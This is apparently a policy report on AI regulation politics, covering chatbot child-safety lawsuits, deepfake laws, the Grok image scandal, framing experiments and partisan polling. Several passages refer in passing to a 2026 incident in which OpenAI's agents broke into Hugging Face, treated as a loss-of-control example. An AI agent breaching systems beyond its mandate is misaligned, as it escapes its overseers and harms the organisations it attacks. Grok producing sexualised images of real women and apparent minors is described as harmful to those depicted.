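State attorneys general can act without waiting for a legislature, because they already enforce laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2025 a coalition of 42 wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Republicans from Pennsylvania and West Virginia led the group with Democrats from New Jersey and Massachusetts. Their letter cited at least six deaths, including two teenage suicides and a murder-suicide, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

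A month later Russell Coleman, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, filed the first state lawsuit over chatbot harm, against Character.AI (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit*, 2026). In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and a 42-state coalition then subpoenaed OpenAI (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Republican officials were therefore suing AI companies while a Republican president opposed strict regulation.

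Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. On November 23, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the terms. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had been formed ten days earlier.

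Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI announced on December 2 that it would not transfer the accounts of users under 18 to the buyer, and denied that the deal was "a sale of user data to a data buyer" (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). This met much of what the attorneys general had asked for, though the company did not credit them. The promise covers only users Character.AI knows are minors, and the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that its age checks did not work. The court planned to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

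### Fake nudes and a law that was ready

In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before the site removed it. Two 14-year-old victims, Elliston Berry in Texas and Francesca Mani in New Jersey, probably had more influence on Congress. Classmates had used AI to make fake nude pictures of them in autumn 2023, and it took Berry's family almost nine months to get hers off Snapchat.

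Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024. It makes publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent a crime, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. It also requires websites to remove the images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it without objection in December 2024 and again in February 2025. In the House, 207 Republicans and 202 Democrats voted for it and two Republicans voted against, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Monday, April 28th, 2025*. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

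Cruz said the bill "protects young girls and young women", and Melania Trump, who campaigned for it, spoke of children's dignity, privacy and safety. Klobuchar said victims of online abuse needed legal protection. The same bill could appeal to Republicans as a way to punish criminals and to Democrats as a way to protect women.

The bill did not lose Democratic votes when the president backed it, even though Frances Lee found that presidents tend to divide the Senate on the issues they champion. The Senate had first passed the bill before Trump took office, and Klobuchar had helped write it, so Democrats had a share of the credit to protect. The first lady also campaigned for it more than the president did, which may have made the bill look less like part of his agenda.

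### Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of X discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of real women to make them appear nearly naked. Users could ask for this in a public reply to the woman's own post, and Grok replied publicly, so anyone could see the failure, as with Twitter's cropping tool in 2020. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first limited the feature to paying customers and then restricted it further.

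The Take It Down Act was of limited use because websites had until May 2026 to set up removal procedures and the law does not address tools that make the images. In January the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over AI-made images. This bill, too, already existed, because the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham had first introduced it after the Swift images. The House had still not taken it up on November 17, when Paris Hilton and other advocates held a press conference to demand a vote, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

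The European Union went further and banned "nudification" apps. The Commission had proposed a package in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and delay some of its rules. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament used this package to add the ban after the outrage over Grok. The Parliament and national governments agreed on the ban in May, and it has applied since December 2. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that it covers systems built to make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, as well as systems sold without reasonable safeguards against making them. A general-purpose chatbot like Grok can therefore break the rule even if nobody designed it to undress people.

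| Measure | Who supplied the proposal | Remedy | Votes against | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California companion chatbot law | Padilla (D) | Suicide procedures, reminders to minors, right to sue | 4 | In force since January 2026 |
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Ban for minors, age checks, criminal penalties | None in committee | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| Take It Down Act | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Crime of publication, removal in 48 hours | 2 in the House, none in the Senate | In force |
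| DEFIANCE Act | Durbin (D), Graham (R) | Right to sue | None in the Senate | Awaiting a House vote |
| EU nudification ban | Members of the European Parliament | Ban on selling or using the systems | No simple count, as it was part of a package | Applies since December 2 |

The Senate passed the Take It Down and DEFIANCE Acts by unanimous consent, a procedure in which a bill passes if no senator objects. Because no senator had to vote for the bills, the lack of votes against them is weaker evidence of support than it seems.

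### Why hardly anyone voted no

The obvious explanation is sympathy for the victims, who were young, had names and had done nothing wrong. Psychologists call the extra sympathy people feel for a particular person the identifiable victim effect. Lee and Feeley's 2016 review of the experiments found the effect small on average. But those experiments mostly measured willingness to help or donate, and a politician in a committee room is under much more pressure than someone reading a charity appeal. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote on the GUARD Act, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), so a senator who voted no would have done so in front of them.

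Sympathy alone can't explain the agreement, though. Most of the dead in the Minab school strike were children too, but no American law on AI targeting has followed. Those children were foreign, and the blame would have fallen on the American military, which both parties find much harder to be angry with than a chatbot company.

The Kids Online Safety Act is a closer comparison, because its supporters also included grieving parents and it also targeted technology companies. It would impose a "duty of care" on social media platforms, a legal duty to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In March 2026 a House committee approved a weaker alternative, the KIDS Act, on a party-line vote. One of the main disputes was over preemption, meaning whether the federal law would override state laws on the same subject.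 After a compromise let states keep stricter laws, the bill passed the House 267–117, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports. That was only 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority the procedure required. Even when the victims were children, agreement weakened when a bill regulated the design of large platforms and affected the powers of the states.

The deepfake bills had more existing law to build on than the chatbot bills did. Almost every state already punished people who published intimate pictures without consent, and since 2022 federal law had let victims sue. The 48-hour rule resembles the procedure websites use to remove pirated films. Congress therefore only had to decide whether to treat fake pictures like real ones, and the EU only had to add an entry to its list of prohibited AI practices. The GUARD Act would create a new federal ban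 on a kind of product and require age checks for adults, yet it won every vote in committee. Agreement between the parties therefore doesn't require a basis in existing law, though such a basis may matter more for whether a bill is enacted.

The cost to AI companies suggests the same conclusion. The Take It Down Act does not restrict how anyone develops AI, and Meta and Snap supported it even though they would have to remove the images. When Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, he exempted child-safety laws from the federal preemption he was asking Congress for. Chatbot companies lobbied against the GUARD Act, which would lose them users and money. States have introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and companies have also tried to write the rules there themselves.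 *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes their efforts to exempt some of their most important products.

Sympathetic victims probably explain why so few politicians publicly oppose these bills, while low cost and familiar legal approaches help explain which bills pass. This judgment rests on a handful of cases, and the Take It Down Act had all of these advantages, so nobody can tell which it needed most.

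### Speech, age checks and privacy

Most of the opposition has come from outside the party leaderships. The two House members who voted against the Take It Down Act were Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Massie called it "ripe for abuse" (Caldwell, 2025, *House OKs Anti-'Revenge Porn' Bill Backed by Melania Trump*). Critics worry that anyone can send a removal request, including a politician who dislikes a satirical picture. A website has 48 hours to decide, and the law protects it if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so the safe choice is to delete. Trump gave critics an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself.

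Supporters can reply that the law covers only intimate images, and that anyone who complains must sign the request and identify the picture. Those limits reduce the risk, but the law has no specific penalty for a false request. Privacy groups also objected that it doesn't clearly exempt encrypted messaging services, which cannot see the pictures they carry. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat who had doubts about the bill's scope, supported it after some changes (Biblical Recorder).

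The GUARD Act raises a larger problem, because a company cannot turn away minors without checking everyone's age. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, expects even the weaker KIDS Act to push websites towards checking driving licences, passports and faces. Supporters of age checks can cite a June 2025 Supreme Court decision that upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic sites. But the Court might treat age checks on chatbots differently, because people also use chatbots to write letters and ask about their health. Character.AI's bankruptcy strengthens the privacy objection, because it shows that a company that collects identity documents to protect children can fail, and its records can then be auctioned.

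Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying ineffective ideas from social media bills in a "moral panic", and recommends parental controls and narrower safeguards. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticizes the parental controls in a Senate bill. The charge of panic is hard to sustain against measures like California's suicide procedures, which require little of companies and take nothing away from users. It is stronger against a complete ban for minors, since no court has yet decided how much the chatbots contributed to the deaths that prompted the ban.

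### Does the agreement spread?

Some of the bipartisan cooperation on protecting children has extended to other AI harms. The attorneys general began in 2025 with sexual conversations between chatbots and children, and within months they were writing about delusions among adults. In the Senate, Hawley worked with Blumenthal and Durbin on child safety and on his bills about AI testing and product liability. He and Durbin announced the liability bill two weeks after the parents testified. Working together on child safety led these senators to a shared description of the problem as a careless manufacturer, which they could apply to other harms.

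But legislators who work with the other party on child safety have not always won its support for their other AI bills. In June 2026 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, joined the Utah Republican John Curtis on a bill to protect children from chatbots (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Schiff's MONITOR Act, on licences for advanced models, had no Republican sponsor. The bills differ in both whom they protect and how much they demand, so comparing them cannot show which difference put Republicans off.

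Child safety might also draw attention away from other AI risks. Mollenkamp notes that Hawley's crime subcommittee spent much of this Congress on harms to children online. In November the subcommittee's leaders were trying to add a bill on child sexual exploitation to the annual defence bill, one of the few that Congress passes every year. A politician who has voted for the Take It Down Act can also tell voters that Congress has acted on AI. However, the GUARD Act has been waiting since May alongside the bills on rogue agents, so it has hardly taken their place on the Senate floor. Nobody seems to have measured the effect in either direction.

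Europe offers the clearest example of a popular ban passing together with weaker protection in other areas. The regulation that banned nudification apps also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, by up to 16 months (ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools*, 2026). The Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, so the ban did not cause it. But members of the European Parliament who were uneasy about the delay could vote for the package and tell voters they had banned the apps.

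## Which descriptions of AI risk persuade, and for how long?

The sponsors of laws on chatbots and fake nudes could explain the harm in a sentence. People who want other AI rules have to describe a less familiar danger, and researchers have tested several descriptions on voters and legislators. Most of the tests measure opinions within minutes of reading a message, but a bill may need its supporters to hold those opinions for a year or more.

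### How a framing experiment works

In a framing experiment, researchers randomly assign people to groups and give each group a different description of the same issue. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so any later difference in their opinions comes from the descriptions or from chance. Suppose 1,000 voters take part after the ambulance failure in Port Ellery. Half read that a company sold untested software, and half read that the mayor laid off the human dispatchers. If 68 percent of the first group and 54 percent of the second support the testing bill, the framing effect is 14 percentage points.

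In a 1997 study, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed people news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Those whose report framed the rally as a matter of free speech were more tolerant of it than those whose report framed it as a matter of public order. Not every frame works this well. Researchers usually judge a frame's strength by asking people to rate how effective competing arguments are (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus 2013), so a strong frame is one that people find compelling, whether or not it is accurate.

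The 14 points in Port Ellery would come from a single reading, with no reply from the mayor or the software company. Real voters would hear both accounts many times, often from politicians they already like or dislike.

### Opposing messages and time

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave some participants one frame and others a mixture of opposing frames. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out, leaving people close to the opinions they would have held anyway. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, even when people saw the weak one more often.

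In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman had people read opposing arguments at different times, using the USA Patriot Act and an urban development plan as topics. The effect of the first argument faded, and most people sided with the argument they had read last. People who had formed a firm opinion as they read the first argument were more likely to keep that opinion.

Some effects last longer. In *Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found that a newspaper opinion article moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts. But an opinion article sets out a whole argument, while many AI experiments use headlines or single sentences.

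If the last message usually has an advantage, delay helps whoever speaks just before the vote. Sponsors of AI bills tend to make their case in the weeks after an incident, while companies can wait until the vote is near.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Researchers who study discrimination and misinformation have often complained that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were American except 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines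 in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest did not change. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses, than to cause a catastrophe.

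One of the results is less clear-cut than the title. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. On balance, the evidence suggests that reading about extinction does not distract people from present harms, at least when they have just read some headlines.

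The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as proof that the complaint "simply is not true". That goes too far, because critics also say that concern about extinction takes up officials' time and funders' money, which a survey of the public cannot measure. The experiments also took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so people today may find loss of control more plausible than the participants did.

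### Stories for legislators

Schiff and Schiff ran an earlier experiment on state legislators, published in full as *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) and also described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 legislators, randomly assigning each office one of six emails. Some told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Michigan, after a false facial recognition match. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control email only introduced the think tank.

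The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the control email, and expert information did about as well. In both parties, emails about social and ethical problems drew as much engagement as emails about economic competition. Federal strategy documents, by contrast, had favoured economic and geopolitical problems, according to *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*.

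A rise of 30 percent can be small in absolute terms. If ten of every hundred offices had clicked on the control email, thirteen would have clicked on a story. Clicking also takes almost no effort and doesn't commit a legislator to a vote. The experiment shows that in 2021 legislators of both parties would look at a story about a wrongful arrest, but it doesn't show that they would vote the same way on a bill about one.

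### What voters find compelling

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

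Messages about jobs scored highest in the survey, followed by messages about children. Extinction scored lowest on average and ranked last or second to last for most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly overall but appealed to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The three messages about children scored almost equally well, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording.

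Because this method forces people to choose between messages, it ranks them well but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is. The lowest-ranked message could persuade most people who read it alone, and the top one might change few minds. The test also didn't include any messages from opponents.

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to scripts. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

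For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face breach. The breach was already on politicians' agenda, but most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Several people mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* or *Terminator*, but the comparison now made the danger seem real instead of silly.

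The rounds differed in two ways besides the breach, however. The second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the breach. It also tested an opposing script promising cures, cheap food and patient tutors, which participants mostly disbelieved. AI companies might write a more persuasive one, particularly if it addressed China.

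### What each frame asks for

How a risk is described also affects which remedy seems sensible and which old party argument comes to mind. A description can persuade people and still lead to a rule that does little about the danger its authors care about.

| Frame | Existing commitments it touches | Remedy it implies | Evidence of its hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Republicans on family and crime, Democrats on consumer protection | Age limits, safer design, right to sue | Second in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, with laws already in force |
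| Product liability | Republicans on personal responsibility, Democrats on suing companies | Lawsuits after harm | Bills with sponsors from both parties, but no published test by party |
| Loss of control | No settled party position, but Republicans distrust broad emergency powers | Testing, incident reports, shutdown controls | Conservatives and liberals responded in Engagious's second round |
| Extinction | Few until Trump called the fear a hoax | Licences, pauses, treaties | Raises concern, but last in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking |
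| Discrimination | Democrats on civil rights, Republicans on political bias | Audits, reports on race and sex | Both parties clicked in 2021, but Colorado's insurance bill split them |
| Jobs | Democrats on unions, populist Republicans on workers | Retraining, limits on automation, income support | First in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking |
| National security | Both parties, Republicans more strongly | Government testing, secure laboratories, export controls | Weapons messages appealed to Trump voters |
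| Race with China | Both parties, Republicans more strongly | Fewer rules, or tighter controls on chips | Both parties clicked in 2021 |

The product liability frame fits the views of Republicans who dislike new agencies, and Engagious found that conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation". But liability is effective only if the company can pay. A developer whose system caused a disaster might go bankrupt, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue, so the frame works best for medium-sized harms.

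The word "bias" means something different to each party. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) predicted that Republicans would oppose content moderation aimed at reducing bias but might accept the same kind of moderation for safety. Idaho's 2019 law on court software followed a similar pattern. Advocates who drop the word may win votes, but they may also lose the bill's provisions on discrimination.

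*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the communications research group FrameWorks Institute, recommends that advocates keep talking about bias but spend less time on harms that sound inevitable. It suggests they explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. This may help persuade voters who feel that nothing can be done, but it does less to persuade a legislator who objects to collecting data on race.

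Jobs are the theme that people rank highest, but they may not lead people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people cared deeply about their work but rarely saw losing it as a political matter. Many thought it was their own responsibility to retrain. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, designed a more direct test. Its plan, described in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to assign people at random to read about different harms and then see whether they would take real steps, such as signing a petition. In its trial of 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026, job losses scored 58 out of 100 for willingness to act, environmental harm 100 and extinction 14.

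Brodeur and colleagues also found that negative messages about AI's energy use made people more supportive of regulation and less supportive of subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

### The race with China

The China frame is the most common reply to all the others. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Joni Ernst used it in September 2026. The argument is that AI will be decisive for military and economic power, that China will not slow down, and that American rules therefore give China the lead. If you accept all three steps, almost any domestic rule looks dangerous, however well it would protect children or workers.

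The same worry can also lead to more regulation. If advanced AI decides who holds power, it makes sense to stop China from buying the chips or stealing the models. President Biden's administration began broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, and the same reasoning supports security rules for AI companies. Engagious found conservatives more worried than liberals that China would get chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself, but most of these men supported a binding international agreement rather than leaving America without rules.

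Advocates can therefore answer the frame without denying the rivalry, by proposing rules that also make American models harder to steal or that take effect when China accepts similar ones. The second kind is weaker, since China could keep an American law from taking effect by refusing to sign. These focus groups also provide little evidence of how Republicans would vote on a treaty once their own leaders opposed it.

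### Extinction first, or concrete harms first?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. Some researchers objected that the letter neglected people whom AI was already harming. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes how the dispute hardened into two stereotyped camps, which it calls Ethics and Alignment. It argues that both sides distrust AI companies and support many of the same policies. They disagree partly about how likely AI is to escape human control. The July breach gave the Alignment side a real example, though breaking into a company's systems is far less severe than human extinction.

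The dispute over messages is separate from the two camps' disagreement about the facts, since someone who fears extinction above all may still think it a poor way to start a conversation. Trippenbach and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, say that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage most easily with things that relate to their own lives. They admit that they infer this from research on other subjects. Their best evidence is the message ranking, and they add that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of chatbot suicides in August 2025. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, similarly says in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that AI must resonate as an issue "affecting people's material lives".

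Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots will produce safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could later apply to catastrophic risks too. They concede that the campaign might stop at age limits for chatbots. New York's ban on companion chatbots for minors is close to that outcome.

The strongest reason to talk openly about extinction is that anyone who wants licences or a pause eventually has to explain why a company should not build a system that has not yet hurt anybody, and citing a child's death does not explain that. There is some evidence that talking about extinction persuades people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who had known less about the subject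 changed their estimates more. Wilson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, had people spend about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79 percent said they were more concerned and 80 percent said they were more supportive of federal rules.

Neither result is strong evidence about the public. The Harvard audience chose to attend, had no comparison group, and began with an already very high estimate of 50 percent. Wilson's participants reported their own change of mind just after reading material designed to change it. Better evidence comes from politics. ControlAI, a British campaign group that talks openly about extinction, has persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. In Washington, Jacob Coxon's warning seems to have drawn a stronger reaction from Congress than the breach had.

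The two sides mostly have evidence about different audiences. Warnings of extinction have persuaded some politicians and people already interested in the issue, while concrete harms do better when ordinary voters choose what matters to them. A campaign could use both, and Engagious recommends starting with jobs and children, then the breach, and only then catastrophe and specific rules. The choice may also not be all-important, because participants in Engagious's first round supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing, incident reports and a kill switch, but not a pause or licences, so the finding is not evidence of support for those stronger remedies.

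### How to tell whether a frame has stuck

None of these experiments followed a message through a legislative session. Survey respondents also answer without pressure from party leaders, and strong arguments count for less once voters see the parties as far apart. A better sign of whether a message lasts would be what legislators say after news coverage fades and their opponents have replied.

One way to test whether a frame lasts is to pick a starting date, wait a year, and then count the members of Congress who use the frame in bills, hearings and press releases over the next three months. The frame has stuck if at least a third of those members come from each party and they attach it to broadly the same remedy. If 30 members use it and only three are Republicans, it fails. The one-third threshold is arbitrary, so researchers should fix it before they count. They should also exclude members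 who mention a frame only to attack it. Otherwise, a post like Trump's "hoax" post would count as support for the extinction frame.

Child protection would probably pass the test. In May 2026, 19 months after Megan Garcia's lawsuit, Republicans made up 35 percent of the GUARD Act's sponsors. Product liability is doubtful. Bills based on the idea were still appearing a year after Hawley and Durbin's, but its Republican support depends heavily on Hawley. Loss of control can be tested from July 2027, a year after the breach, and extinction from September 2027 if Coxon's resignation is the starting date.

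The race with China would easily meet the first condition, since members of both parties have invoked it for years. It would fail the second, because some of them want to remove rules on AI companies and others want to add them.

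## How far are American voters divided by party over AI?

In autumn 2026, most Republicans and most Democrats told pollsters that they wanted more regulation of AI. They agreed less about particular remedies and whom to trust with them. Pollsters also got very different results from questions that differed by only a few words.

### Concern since 2021

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. According to its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, 37 percent were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 52 percent in 2023. The share has hardly changed since, and was again 52 percent in June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

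In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the figures were 50 and 51 percent, according to Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The gap shrank from 13 points to one because Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more concerned. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

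Party loyalty probably explains some of this, since Republicans had less reason to worry once their own president was promoting AI. But Democratic concern rose from 31 to 46 percent between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause of that rise.

Party loyalty is easier to see when the question mentions the government. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, according to the Pew Research Center. By February 2026, Democrats were the more sceptical party, according to Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. A separate survey in March 2025 had already found that 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI. More Democrats trusted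 the European Union to do it than trusted the United States.

A voter can therefore want strict rules and still doubt that the current administration would enforce them. That doubt complicates the case for bills like the SAFE AI Act, which would give emergency powers to a member of the president's cabinet.

In the Harris Poll's ratings of AI companies, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, The Washington Times reported. Anthropic, which Harris first included in 2026, had a gap of only one point.

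### What voters wanted in autumn 2026

Three polls from late September and early October are the best recent evidence. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

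Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters over six days ending on October 5. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the poll. A third of Republicans also thought the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

The third poll, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes from Navigator Research, a Democratic-aligned project. It found that 66 percent of respondents wanted more regulation and 12 percent wanted less. More regulation had the support of 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans, a gap of 13 points. Support was lowest among independents, at 56 percent.

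The table sets these results beside the older Pew surveys and a Fox News poll from May 2026.

| What people said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Would prioritise protecting the public interest | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator, October 2026 | 46% | 34% | 12 |
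| Want more regulation | Navigator, October 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Have little or no trust in the US to regulate AI | Pew, March 2025 | 56% | 38% | 18 |
| Want stricter government regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Think AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Want limits on building data centres | Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 69% | 43% | 26 |

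Some gaps in the table are unreliable. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample, about 5 points for a party that makes up about a third of it, and about 7 points for the difference between two such parties. A 22-point gap is far too large to be chance, but a 6-point gap in a survey of that size could be. For the same reason, the difference between Navigator's 13-point gap and Reuters/Ipsos's 19-point gap may mean very little.

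The widest gap is over limits on data centres, which most Republicans did not support. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties' supporters thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. But Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats cared more about the environment, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Republicans and Democrats who agree that AI needs "more regulation" may therefore want quite different laws.

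Some of these polls come from sponsors with an interest in the results. Navigator's research helps Democrats choose their messages, so its figures need checking against other polls, which support them in this case. Reuters/Ipsos also found 61 percent of Republicans in favour of more rules. Rasmussen Reports, whose polls have usually leaned Republican, found in September that 64 percent of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, while 26 percent preferred to leave it to the free market. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in February and March that 65 percent thought the government had done too little. These pollsters have different politics and asked different questions, but their totals are within two points of one another.

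The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI rules, surveyed likely voters in contested districts and states in January 2026. Its *New Polling* reports that 55 percent of voters in battleground Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks and 19 percent were more excited about its growth. Pew's result for all adults in June showed a wider gap, 52 percent to 9. When a poll's sponsor has a stake in the issue, the choice of questions is usually a bigger worry than false numbers, because a group that wants regulation has little reason to ask what voters would sacrifice for it.

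### What voters would give up for safety

In a Politico poll published on September 16, 63 percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet Goddard (2026) notes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

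Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seemed to find the opposite. In that poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. On a separate question about pace, 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted to slow down.

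The two results are compatible because the pollsters mentioned different downsides. Quinnipiac's question about standards mentioned slower development, which would not noticeably hurt most people. Politico's respondents had to consider losing to a rival. A senator could accurately cite either the 86 percent or the split as public opinion.

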